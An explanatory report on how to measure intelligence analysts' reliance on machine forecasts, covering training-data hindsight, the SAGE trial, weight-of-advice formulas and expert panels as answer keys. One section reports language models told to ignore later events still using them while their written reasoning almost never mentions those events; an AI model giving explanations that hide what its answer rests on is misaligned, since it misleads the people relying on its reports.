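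The accepted answer to a past case can change as new records appear. As of 29 October 1962, the CIA had identified no nuclear warheads in Cuba, only storage bunkers under construction. Knowt's *US Intelligence in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a set of study notes, reports that Russian sources later revealed tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had missed. An evaluator who asked whether there were nuclear weapons in Cuba would have scored "yes" as unconfirmed in 1962 and as right decades later. In November 1962, the CIA could account for at least 36 missiles, while the Soviet Union claimed to have delivered 42. That disagreement affects a question about how many missiles there were, but not one about whether there were any. The safest questions are those whose answers would stay the same under any plausible revision.

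### Aids that learned the outcome in training

A current language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so its advice about September 1962 comes with hindsight. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by telling models to use only what was known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this approach on nine models with 477 yes/no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cut-offs, and the other 276 after the latest one.

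If the instruction worked fully, the models would do equally well on both sets of questions. Telling them to ignore everything after 1 January 2023 reduced their advantage on the older questions, but 52% of it remained. The instruction worked worst for politics and geopolitics, where it removed only 33% of the advantage, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress. If so, this method is especially unreliable for tests that use past intelligence cases.

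Reading a model's explanation does not reveal the problem either. When models trained for reasoning had to write out their thinking, almost 99% of their accounts did not mention later events. Yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than other models did (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score). In a study of reliance, analysts would see advice that seems to follow from the evidence in the file, although the model may have started from the answer. Following that advice would serve them well in the test, but it might teach them to trust the model more than they should in real work.

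To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a late enough cut-off to have learned the answers, and its Brier score was 0.136. GPT-5.1 had an earlier cut-off and scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is good evidence of leakage, but it comes from only one pair of models. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cut-off as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another.

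Published cut-off dates are unreliable. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events up to a few months later. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't add newer information through the model's standing instructions.

An evaluator who only wants to know how analysts respond to good and bad advice can avoid the problem by writing the advice in advance, as with McCone's argument. But to measure reliance on a particular language model, the evaluator needs events the model could not have learned about.

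### Events after the training cut-off

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the first weeks of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, which began after the training cut-off of the models they tested. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, and wrote 42 questions that they could later check against events. For each moment, the models received only news articles published beforehand. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The researchers dropped the oldest articles when the text became too long but did not otherwise select or summarise the material, so hindsight influenced the evidence less than it would in a hand-picked file.

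Hindsight probably still influenced the choice of moments. The researchers asked five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, combined the answers with a review of the news, and picked turning points. If most of the files end just before or after a dramatic event, an aid that always predicts escalation may look better than it should. Picking dramatic days can therefore bias a test in the same way as picking famous failures.

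Evaluators also need to check the dates of the evidence. In one answer quoted for 28 February, Mojtaba Khamenei has already been appointed Iran's supreme leader, but the paper's own timeline puts the appointment on 3 March. A news site may have updated an article without changing its date, or the quotation may belong to a later date. Evaluators who download old articles should look for such updates, because even one added sentence can reveal an answer.

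The answers are also provisional. Li and colleagues counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time they wrote the paper, which gave each question at least a week. Some of their "no" answers may therefore mean "not yet". They say explicitly that they do not regard the questions as a conventional benchmark.

No analysts took part, so the study contains no data on reliance, but its records could supply the advice for a study that measures it. The day before the strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave diplomatic pressure a higher chance of prevailing over military action than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. An evaluator could show each participant one of these answers, so that some would get good advice and others bad advice, all from real models working with the same articles. The researchers also found that the models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than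 on ambiguous political ones, so a test should include both.

Participants who don't know what happened are hard to find. Analysts are unlikely to remember the outlook for Algeria in 1956, but they followed the 2026 war in the news. Newer models may also have been trained on accounts of those weeks, so each set of questions can be used only for a short time. An agency could search its own files for recent cases whose outcomes never became public and test analysts from other departments on them. Otherwise it would have to collect analysts' judgments before the outcome is known, which would mean using live forecasting questions instead of past cases.

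## What do forecasting questions that resolve reveal about reliance on machine forecasts?

Nobody knows the answer to a live forecasting question when the analyst considers it, so the analyst can't remember the outcome, the aid's training data can't contain it, and the evaluator can't pick evidence to suit it. The evaluator has to wait to learn the answer, and will learn it only if the question was written so that it would resolve.

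### Writing a question that will resolve

An analyst might write that relations between two countries will probably get worse. To turn this into a question, the evaluator has to settle four things:

| Part | Example | Why the question needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Country A recalls its ambassador from country B | Almost any news could count as "worse" |
| Date | Between 1 January and 31 March | Without a deadline, the answer can never be "no" |
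| Source | A statement by A's foreign ministry | Newspapers may disagree about what happened |
| Rule for unclear cases | A recall "for consultations" counts, but the normal end of a posting does not | People will otherwise argue about it after the event |

The rule for deciding the answer is the easiest part of a forecasting question to neglect. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, mention that in 2023 people were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria amounted to a cessation of hostilities. Numerical questions need a rule too. The OECD and OPEC, whose statistics often supply the answers to economic questions, revise past values when they publish updates, so the question should specify which release counts.

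### Scoring reliance on a probability

The usual sequence of first judgment, advice and final judgment works for live questions too, as long as the final forecast follows the advice straight away. A delay would spoil the measurement, because news keeps arriving on a live question and an analyst who revises a week later may be responding to events. When the questions resolve, the evaluator can set the weight of advice beside the change in Brier score. In this invented example, an analyst answers four questions:

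| First forecast | Aid | Final forecast | Did it happen? | Weight of advice | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 70% | 60% | No | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 10% | 50% | No | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | No | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.36 | 0.213 | 0.203 |

The advice helped slightly, but the aid alone would have scored 0.138. To find out how much weight the analyst should have given it, suppose that the weight has to be the same on every question. The weight with the lowest Brier score is then:

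Best constant weight = 0.5 + (analyst's first Brier score − aid's Brier score) / (2 × average squared gap between their forecasts)

If the analyst and the aid are equally accurate, the best weight on the aid is a half. It rises if the aid is more accurate and falls if the analyst is. A calculated weight below 0 means the analyst should ignore the aid, and one above 1 means the analyst should adopt the aid's estimate.

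In the example, the average squared gap is 0.145 and the best constant weight is 0.76, which would have produced a score of 0.129. The analyst's average weight of 0.36, applied to every question, would have produced 0.152, so moving too little worsened the score by 0.023. The actual score was 0.203, so moving in the wrong places, mostly on the second question, worsened it by another 0.051. These two losses resemble the reliance loss and discrimination loss of Guo and colleagues, but they can also be calculated for an analyst who moves only part of the way.

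Four questions are enough to do the arithmetic but too few to judge the analyst. The analyst's move on the second question hurt accuracy, but it may have been a sound decision with an unlucky outcome. An evaluator needs many questions for luck to average out.

### The SAGE trial

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a large trial of machine forecasts in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* how their system, SAGE, performed from April to November 2019. Workers from the website Amazon Mechanical Turk made forecasts on 398 questions about subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases, oil prices and elections. They earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy.

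The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of SAGE. IARPA's evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a separate website.

| Group | People | Help with the questions | Average score | Score at the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | No charts or machine forecasts | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Data | 190 | Charts of past values | 0.051 | −0.472 |
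| Model | 158 | Charts and a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | 199 | The same, with controls to adjust the forecast | 0.002 | −0.508 |

The scores are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, so that 0 is about average and lower is better. A standard statistical method produced the machine forecasts by projecting each data series from its own past values. These forecasts were available for 177 of the questions, because the other 221 had no suitable data series.

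SAGE also combined everyone's forecasts into one. Its best official combination had a Brier score of 0.3065, while the best from the control group scored 0.3398, so SAGE was about 10% better. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so for a yes/no question it is double the one used elsewhere in this account.)

Very little of that gain came from adding machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues first applied SAGE's formula for combining human forecasts to the control group alone, which produced about 31% of the gain. Applying it to both groups' forecasts together produced about 97%. Adding the machine forecasts produced the remaining 3% or so, even though the formula gave each one as much weight as eight average people on questions with a data series.

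The 97% is not purely human, however, because 357 of the SAGE participants were in groups that could see machine forecasts. The winning combination also included the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people as its rival. In a separate analysis of questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people who could see a machine forecast were 6% better than those from people who could not, but that difference was not statistically significant by itself.

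Individuals with a machine forecast did no better on average than the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that access helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, because the model group was ahead when the best-scoring quarter of each group was compared. Its lead was larger on questions with charts (−0.618 against −0.545). This is reasonable evidence, but scores varied more in the model group than in any other, which could also happen if people followed the machine both when it was right and when it was wrong.

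The interactive controls were meant to overcome reluctance to use algorithms, since earlier research had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it. Participants rarely used them. A 30-minute training course on probability and how to avoid trusting a model too much or too little was more successful. People who took the course went on to forecast more accurately than those who had read general articles about forecasting. But because the course covered both subjects, the result doesn't show that better reliance made the forecasts more accurate.

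### Why a better average is not appropriate reliance

None of these comparisons shows whether people followed the machine in the right cases. Suppose that following it improves a group's scores by 0.05 on half of the questions and worsens them by 0.05 on the other half. The group's average would be the same if everyone had ignored the machine. An evaluator could tell these two situations apart by comparing each person's forecasts before and after the advice, but SAGE did not collect a first forecast and displayed the machine forecast on the same page as the sliders for entering an answer. Participants could also read one another's comments, so the machine was not the only influence on them.

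Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, found a partial way around the missing first forecasts. They used data from an eight-month SAGE tournament, apparently an earlier one, since their example is a question about the South Korean exchange rate in June 2018. They assumed that each forecast blends the person's own belief with the machine's estimate:

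Forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

To estimate what people would have believed without the machine, they used the forecasts of a group that saw only the charts. The average α was 0.86, which leaves a weight of 0.14 for the machine. The spread of the forecasts supports this figure. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards one number, their forecasts bunch together, and the variance shrinks by α². It was 0.073 in one group and 0.052 in the other, which implies an α of 0.84. (The paper's text attaches the larger variance to the group with the machine, but its own model requires the reverse.)

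An average inferred from two groups can still hide very different behaviour. A weight of 0.14 could mean that everyone moved a seventh of the way towards the machine's forecast, or that one person in seven copied it and the others ignored it. The evaluator would want to correct general caution in the first case, but would have to address both copying and ignoring the machine in the second.

A weight of 0.14 on the machine forecast was probably too low. In the 2019 trial, the main statistical models were more accurate than a simple average of the human forecasts, though slightly less accurate than the best combination of those forecasts. If the earlier models were about as good, the formula for the best constant weight suggests at least 0.5 for a typical participant.

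It is harder to say that participants should have known when to rely on the machine forecasts. Abeliuk and colleagues found that only the best forecasters trusted the models when the models could be expected to do well. Knowing when to trust them could in principle have helped a lot, because the machine and the combined human forecasts did badly on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3). But the SAGE researchers found no simple feature of a question that predicted which would do better. When they trained software to identify the cases where the machine would beat the best human combination, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It did somewhat better, at 0.69, at spotting machine forecasts that were worse than giving every option the same probability. A participant with an ordinary web page could hardly have done much better, so a standard that grades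 strategy should not require it.

### Do people use the advice they say they prefer?

Experiments on advice usually use the before-and-after design that SAGE lacked. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two such studies of geopolitical forecasting. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on any subject. These preferences did not affect how far they revised their forecasts. The size of the revision depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

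An agency that asks its analysts which aid they like may therefore learn little about which one will influence them. The result also suggests that if one aid tends to give estimates further from the analysts' own, a difference in the weight of advice may come from that distance rather than from the analysts' opinion of the aid. Evaluators can check for this by comparing cases in which the two aids' estimates were equally far from the analysts' own.

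*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time. The advice always came from the combined forecasts of a crowd, whatever source participants believed it came from, and would have improved accuracy on average. This points to underreliance, although some of the refusals may have been right. The average weight of advice also needs a second figure beside it, because someone who moves halfway on every question and someone who fully adopts every other piece of advice both average 0.5.

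Analysts often have to decide whether to consult an aid. In the third of those studies, participants could choose their advice and most often picked hybrid advice, even when viewing advice would reduce their possible bonus. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two further experiments, in which people had to ask for advice before deciding whether to revise their forecasts. People again tended to choose hybrid advisers when they could, but they revised their forecasts no differently whichever source they had chosen. Having hybrid advice available also did not make them more accurate, contrary to Himmelstein's 2022 prediction.

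When people were charged for advice, they asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy each time they asked. But they also lost the smaller gains from the advice they no longer requested, so charging isn't necessarily a good idea. To an evaluator, an aid that takes effort to consult will therefore seem more useful per consultation than one that is always on the screen, even if both give identical advice.

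### Using resolved questions again

Researchers can use the records of a finished tournament to study questions that its organisers didn't consider. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used two forecasting datasets, among others, to test a rule for combining human and machine judgments. Under this rule, one person and a machine judge the case separately. Their answer is accepted if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

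Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, with unrelated errors. The rule then produces the right answer in three situations:

Both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560

First person and tiebreaker right, machine wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098

Machine and tiebreaker right, first person wrong: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

The total is 82.6%, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people and 80% for the machine alone. The rule needs an average of 1.38 people per case, while a vote that stops as soon as two people agree needs 2.42.

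To apply this to the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Berger and colleagues kept only yes/no questions and only people who had not seen machine forecasts. They dropped forecasts made in the last week before a question resolved, when the answer may have become obvious, and converted probabilities into "yes" or "no" at 50%. That left 52 of the 398 questions, with 1,055 forecasts by 111 people. They took another 422 questions from ForecastBench, which compares people with language models.

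The rule beat a majority vote in both sets and in four others from outside forecasting, but it never beat the machine alone. In the forecasting competition, people agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the machine, so the tiebreaker would often have repeated the first person's mistake, which may explain these results.

Resolved questions like these provide two of the three judgments needed to measure reliance, an independent human forecast and a machine forecast. The third is the person's final judgment after seeing the machine's advice. Nobody in this analysis saw any advice, so it does not measure reliance. With the outcomes, an evaluator can still calculate the best constant weight for combining the two forecasts before recruiting any analysts. The final judgments have to come from new participants, who may know what happened by then.

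### How good are language models compared with skilled people?

The statistical models in SAGE worked only on questions with a data series. A language model can give a probability for almost any question, so its accuracy determines how much reliance is appropriate across a much wider range of intelligence work.

How much people should rely on a model's forecasts depends partly on who is using them. On the ForecastBench questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was more accurate than majority votes of up to 15 members of the public. Skilled forecasters are harder to beat. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models of about the same age 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The best model had a Brier score of 0.161, while Metaculus's combined human forecast scored 0.084 (lower is better).

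The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, which would make this gap too small. Spiro removed the questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the scores became 0.212 and 0.100. But this filter also removed questions that the models answered well without knowing the outcome, so it probably makes them look worse than they were. The models also had no access to news, and a combined forecast is usually better than a single analyst's.

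These figures are too old to decide how far an analyst should follow a model in late 2026. Spiro reports that in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, models improved steadily but stayed behind its best human forecasters. Further improvement could change how much weight an analyst should give a model. If an analyst has a Brier score of 0.10, an aid has a score of 0.21, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.15, the best constant weight on the aid is 0.13. Someone who behaves like the SAGE participants then relies on it about the right amount. If a newer aid scores 0.08 with the same gap, the best weight is 0.57, and the same behaviour is serious underreliance. An agency would have to test its current model and its own analysts on the same open questions, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

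Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had already spread to human forecasts. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and measured how far the community forecast moved between the end of October and the following February. It tended to move towards the forecasts the models would produce, but the outcome could explain this, since both human and model forecasts tend towards the truth. After he allowed for the outcome, the remaining association with the models' forecasts was 0.023.

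That number is effectively a weight of advice, because it compares how far the forecast moved with how far it was from the model's estimate. It was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from −0.027 to 0.073. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. A more basic problem is that he obtained the models' estimates in 2025, so no forecaster could have seen them in early 2023. If ChatGPT influenced people that winter, it may have moved their forecasts in a different direction. The test can't rule out reliance, but it is an interesting attempt to detect it without knowing who consulted a model.

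The three models also made similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation is unavoidable because some outcomes are unpredictable. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. Still, an analyst who asks a second model to check the first should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

### Questions chosen because they will resolve

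An agency that scores its own reports can count the judgments that never resolved. Tournament organisers exclude most such judgments before anyone forecasts them. Every question in the SAGE results had an answer, so there are no unresolved questions from which to calculate a range like the 14% to 79% in the earlier example. There is also no list of the questions that the organisers could not or did not want to ask.

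The selection also depends on the aid, because SAGE offered a chart and a machine forecast only where it had a regular series of past values. The trial's evidence on reliance on that forecast therefore comes mainly from questions about exchange rates, prices and counts of events. Intelligence analysts deal with many cases that have few precedents. Mellers and colleagues point out that there has been only one Syrian civil war, and earlier civil wars are too few and too different to support a strong statistical model. An analyst who learned to trust a machine on oil prices might be wrong to trust it on the course of a war, yet that trust would look appropriate in a test confined to oil prices.

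Turning a judgment into a question that resolves can also change what is being asked. An analyst who wants to know whether relations between two countries are getting worse might ask instead whether one will recall its ambassador. Such recalls are rare, so an aid that always gives them a low probability will have an excellent Brier score, but that doesn't make it a good guide to whether relations are getting worse.

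Short horizons are a smaller problem for some units than for others. The SAGE questions stayed open for 87 days on average and never longer than eight months, because the trial had to end. Most of the Canadian unit's forecasts have a fairly similar time frame, but an estimate of another country's weapons in ten years' time has a much longer horizon.

Using public information and lay participants affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. An analyst with a secret report that the aid lacked may have good reason to reject advice that a member of the public should accept. But the analyst may also give the report too much weight because it is secret. The SAGE results suggest that skilled forecasters use machine forecasts better than average forecasters do, but they don't show whether experienced analysts have the same skill as people who do well in forecasting tournaments.

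An evaluator can reduce the selection problem by drawing a random sample of judgments from the agency's reports, trying to turn each into a forecasting question before anyone knows the outcome, and recording every failure. If 40 out of 100 become questions that still capture what the analyst meant, the agency knows how much of its work the results represent and what kinds of judgment are missing. Waiting will not settle the other 60, so somebody has to decide what the evidence supported.

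## Can a panel of experts stand in for the missing answer?

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most medical conditions lack a single error-free test, so doctors often have no perfect standard for evaluating a new one. They reviewed studies in which a panel of experts supplied the diagnosis instead. An intelligence agency could use a panel in the same way for judgments that events never prove right or wrong. The panel's verdict would be proxy ground truth, a substitute for the unknown answer, and the procedure for reaching it is called adjudication.

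Even a fairly good panel can spoil a measurement of reliance. In an example worked out below, a panel that is right 85% of the time makes overreliance look almost twice as high as it is.

### What to ask the experts

An evaluator can ask experts what happened, what the evidence warranted, or what probability a vague report implied. These tasks require different files, as the 1962 Cuba estimate shows:

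| Task | Question | What the experts read |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what happened | Did the Soviet Union have medium-range missiles in Cuba by the end of October? | Everything known today |
| Decide what the evidence warranted | Did the evidence on 19 September make such a deployment likely? | Only the reporting that analysts had on that date |
| Infer a probability | How likely would a reader of the estimate think a deployment was? | Only the estimate |

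The first two tasks produce an answer key. Inferring a probability instead supplies the number that an analyst never wrote down, which the evaluator needs to calculate the weight of advice and the Brier score.

The first two tasks are easy to confuse. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an app for urgent care, a committee of three general practitioners decided what illness each patient had. Where possible, they also received the patient's answers to a survey two to three weeks after the visit. Using the survey is sensible for finding out what was wrong with the patient, but to decide what the doctor should have concluded during the visit, the committee would have had to work without it.

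### How to run the panel

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Write the question and set the cut-off date for evidence.
2. Remove the aid's output and the analyst's judgments from the file.
3. Have each expert answer alone and give reasons.
4. Let the experts discuss the cases on which they disagree.
5. Take a final vote that includes the option "undecidable".
6. Send some of the cases to a second panel as a check.

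The panel must not see the aid's output, because experts who use it to reach their verdict will agree with it too often. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, the researchers withheld most of the results under study from their panels for this reason, but included those from one test that clinics already use routinely. Experts also shouldn't know whether the analyst followed the aid, since they may want to side with a colleague.

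Deleting an aid's recommendation from a file may not remove all of the aid's influence. The committee in the urgent-care trial did not see the doctors' diagnoses or know which patients were in the control group. But its files included a medical history generated by the app, so a symptom the app recorded wrongly could have misled both the doctor and the committee. An intelligence panel has the same problem if its file includes a summary the aid wrote.

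Individual answers show how far the experts agree before they influence one another, and limit the power of dominant members. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a three-member panel in which one expert felt that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion, even though a facilitator was there to make sure everyone could speak. The paper mentions a majority vote on the individual answers as a quicker alternative, and cites earlier research in which this was about as accurate as forcing a consensus. An agency with little expert time could therefore save discussion for cases where the panel disagrees.

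Several experts are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

But if all three experts rely on the same mistaken report, their majority verdict is no better than one expert's. Discussion can also make experts' judgments depend on one another, so agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the verdict is reliable. A second panel that works separately is a better check. The ear researchers split six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 patients.

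If experts can't mark a case "undecidable", they have to guess, and their guesses go into the answer key as facts. Allowing that option still leaves the hardest cases without answers, so the evaluator should report how many there are and calculate a range for overreliance, as with any other unresolved judgments.

### Do experts agree on what happened?

Two outside experts determined the outcomes of the Canadian forecasts, each working on a different set. Mandel and Barnes also had both experts code the same 50 forecasts, and the experts agreed on 90% of them. That is good, though with only 50 forecasts the underlying agreement rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. Most of the other outcomes depended on one expert's opinion.

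Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, took more precautions. They extracted 237 predicted events from 14 documents and rewrote each as a statement about the past. At least two raters then researched each statement separately, without seeing the original document or knowing whether it had predicted the event would happen. The raters judged each statement on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle.

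When two raters both gave an answer, they agreed 79% of the time. In one disagreement, one rater thought that Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq, and another thought it had not. The researchers settled the outcomes of 187 of the 237 events, leaving about a fifth unresolved, similar to the share of ambiguous outcomes in the Canadian data.

Lehner and colleagues used the rate of agreement to estimate how accurate the raters were. If two raters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

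Agreement = accuracy² + (1 − accuracy)²

Agreement of 79% implies that each rater was right 88% of the time. The same calculation gives about 95% for the Canadian coders, although this estimate is rough because they could also choose "partial" and "unknown".

These estimates assume that the raters' errors are unrelated, which agreement can't confirm. Two raters who trust the same false news story will agree perfectly and both be wrong. Agreement is also easy when nearly all the answers are the same. If 95 of 100 predicted coups never took place, two raters who answer "no" every time without looking will agree on all 100. Their estimated accuracy under the formula would be perfect, even though they missed all five coups that happened.

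### Do experts agree on the quality of reasoning?

Deciding what the evidence warranted means judging how good an argument is, and people disagree more about that than about whether a coup took place. The most relevant evidence comes from *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), which tested the official American standards for intelligence analysis.

The United States adopted these standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) lists nine elements of good analysis, such as describing how credible the sources are, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. A government office uses a detailed rating scale to check whether reports meet the standards.

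Marcoci and colleagues recruited 15 people who had marked essays and had begun or completed a research degree in the arts or humanities. After two hours of training, the recruits spent four days rating 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine elements, omitting the one that requires knowledge of earlier reports. The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means differences in scores come more from the reports and less from the raters.

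| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By the usual convention, reliability below 0.40 is poor and reliability above 0.75 is excellent. Marcoci and colleagues advise agencies to use at least three raters, since real reports are harder to judge than those in the experiment. Improving the criteria can be as useful as adding raters. When they dropped the criterion on visual information, which the raters applied very inconsistently, the reliability of three raters rose to 0.76, nearly as high as with six raters on the full scale.

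Marcoci and colleagues point out that consistent ratings need not be accurate. Averaging removes individual quirks but keeps any mistake that the raters share or that the scale contains. Some raters complained that reports earned points for having headings and separate sections, even when the content was thin. One said that a report had scored highly without addressing the question. A larger panel using the same scale would have scored that report more consistently without correcting the error.

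One of the eight criteria is "makes accurate judgments", but its levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". Raters therefore graded how clearly and firmly a report expressed its judgments, not whether they were right. If an aid writes tidy drafts with firm conclusions, an analyst who accepts a mistaken conclusion could score well. An evaluator who wants to know which answer was warranted should ask raters directly instead of using a general quality score.

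Agencies may prefer expert review to scoring. Lehner and colleagues wrote in a 2010 paper that many people in American intelligence resisted measuring accuracy and preferred critical reviews of analysis. They warned that experts in other fields who relied only on such reviews often drew lessons that measurement showed to be wrong.

### Can readers infer what a vague report meant?

Lehner and colleagues asked readers to infer probabilities from the text of vague forecasts. Three readers who did this for the same 201 events were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.70. But some tended to give higher probabilities than others, with averages ranging from 62% to 71%.

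Stastny and Lehner used this method in 2018 to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the American agencies, where analysts traded shares in possible events and the price served as a forecast. They turned statements in the reports into 99 questions. Five experienced analysts then gave their own forecasts, read the reports, and inferred the probability each report implied. The market's forecasts were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth than the probabilities inferred from the reports.

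Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the readers could not have put aside forecasts they had just made. In the study's own data, he found that their inferences were correlated with their personal forecasts (0.52). The readers who forecast best also inferred the most accurate probabilities (0.98). He then compared the Brier scores:

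| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Probabilities inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The five readers, each working alone, were about as accurate as the market. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

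The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. A reader's own forecast and a report should agree to some extent because both are based on the same facts, and the figure of 0.98 comes from only five people. Stastny and Lehner had used a better test for bias, which compared readers of the same report. Readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they inferred from the report were on the same side of the average inference 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored their own views. This suggests a modest bias, although the test doesn't measure how far apart the numbers were. Mandel is still right that the study can't establish how accurate the reports were, because the result depends partly on who read them.

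The same weakness would affect a measure of reliance. Suppose an analyst starts at 40%, the aid advises 80%, and the final report refers to "a serious risk". If a reader takes this to mean 50%, the weight of advice is 0.25. If another takes it to mean 70%, the weight is 0.75. Even larger differences have occurred. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of the analysts answered, their inferences were 50 or more percentage points apart.

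Evaluators should not ask readers for their own forecasts first, and Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who don't know the subject. Mandel proposes new trials in which analysts use the seven probability terms in ICD 203, with numerical equivalents established separately, or give numbers from the start. For a new study of reliance, asking for numbers is simplest because nobody has to infer probabilities from words.

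### How panel errors inflate overreliance

Suppose analysts and their aid initially disagree on 1,000 yes/no judgments, and the aid is right on 80% of them. The analysts follow the aid's advice 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so true overreliance is 30%. The answer key comes from a panel that is right 85% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's.

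| Aid | Panel | Cases | Panel's view of the advice | Analyst follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 | Right | 612 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | Wrong | 108 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | Wrong | 51 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Right | 9 |

The panel calls the advice wrong in 290 cases, but the advice was right in 120 of these (41%). Measured overreliance is (108 + 51)/290, or 55%. RSR appears to be 0.45 but is actually 0.70.

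The distortion is so large because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. If the panel misjudges even a modest share of the 800 pieces of right advice, it adds many cases to the "wrong" group, and the analysts followed nine tenths of them. Measured underreliance rises only from 10% to 13%, since the analysts rejected 89 of the 710 pieces of advice that the panel calls right.

A better aid makes the problem worse:

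| Aid's accuracy | Panel's accuracy | Share of "wrong" advice that was right | Measured overreliance (true figure 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 41% | 55% |
| 80% | 95% | 17% | 40% |
| 80% | 99% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 85% | 77% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 60% |

If an agency improved its aid from 80% to 95% accuracy and kept the same panel, its measured overreliance would rise from 55% to 76% even though its analysts behaved as before. Even a panel as accurate as the Canadian coders seem to have been would overstate overreliance by a third with the 80% aid.

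If the evaluator knows how often the panel is wrong, a correction can undo the damage. Lehner and colleagues used the same idea to adjust for their raters' errors:

True share = (share according to the panel − panel's error rate) / (1 − 2 × panel's error rate)

The evaluator applies the formula separately to the advice that analysts followed and the advice they rejected. Analysts followed 780 pieces of advice, of which the panel calls 159, or 20.4%, wrong. The formula corrects this estimate to 7.7%, or 60 pieces. Analysts rejected the other 220 pieces, of which the panel calls 131 wrong, and the formula corrects this to 140. The corrected total is therefore 200 wrong pieces, of which analysts followed 60. This gives an overreliance rate of 30%, which matches the true rate.

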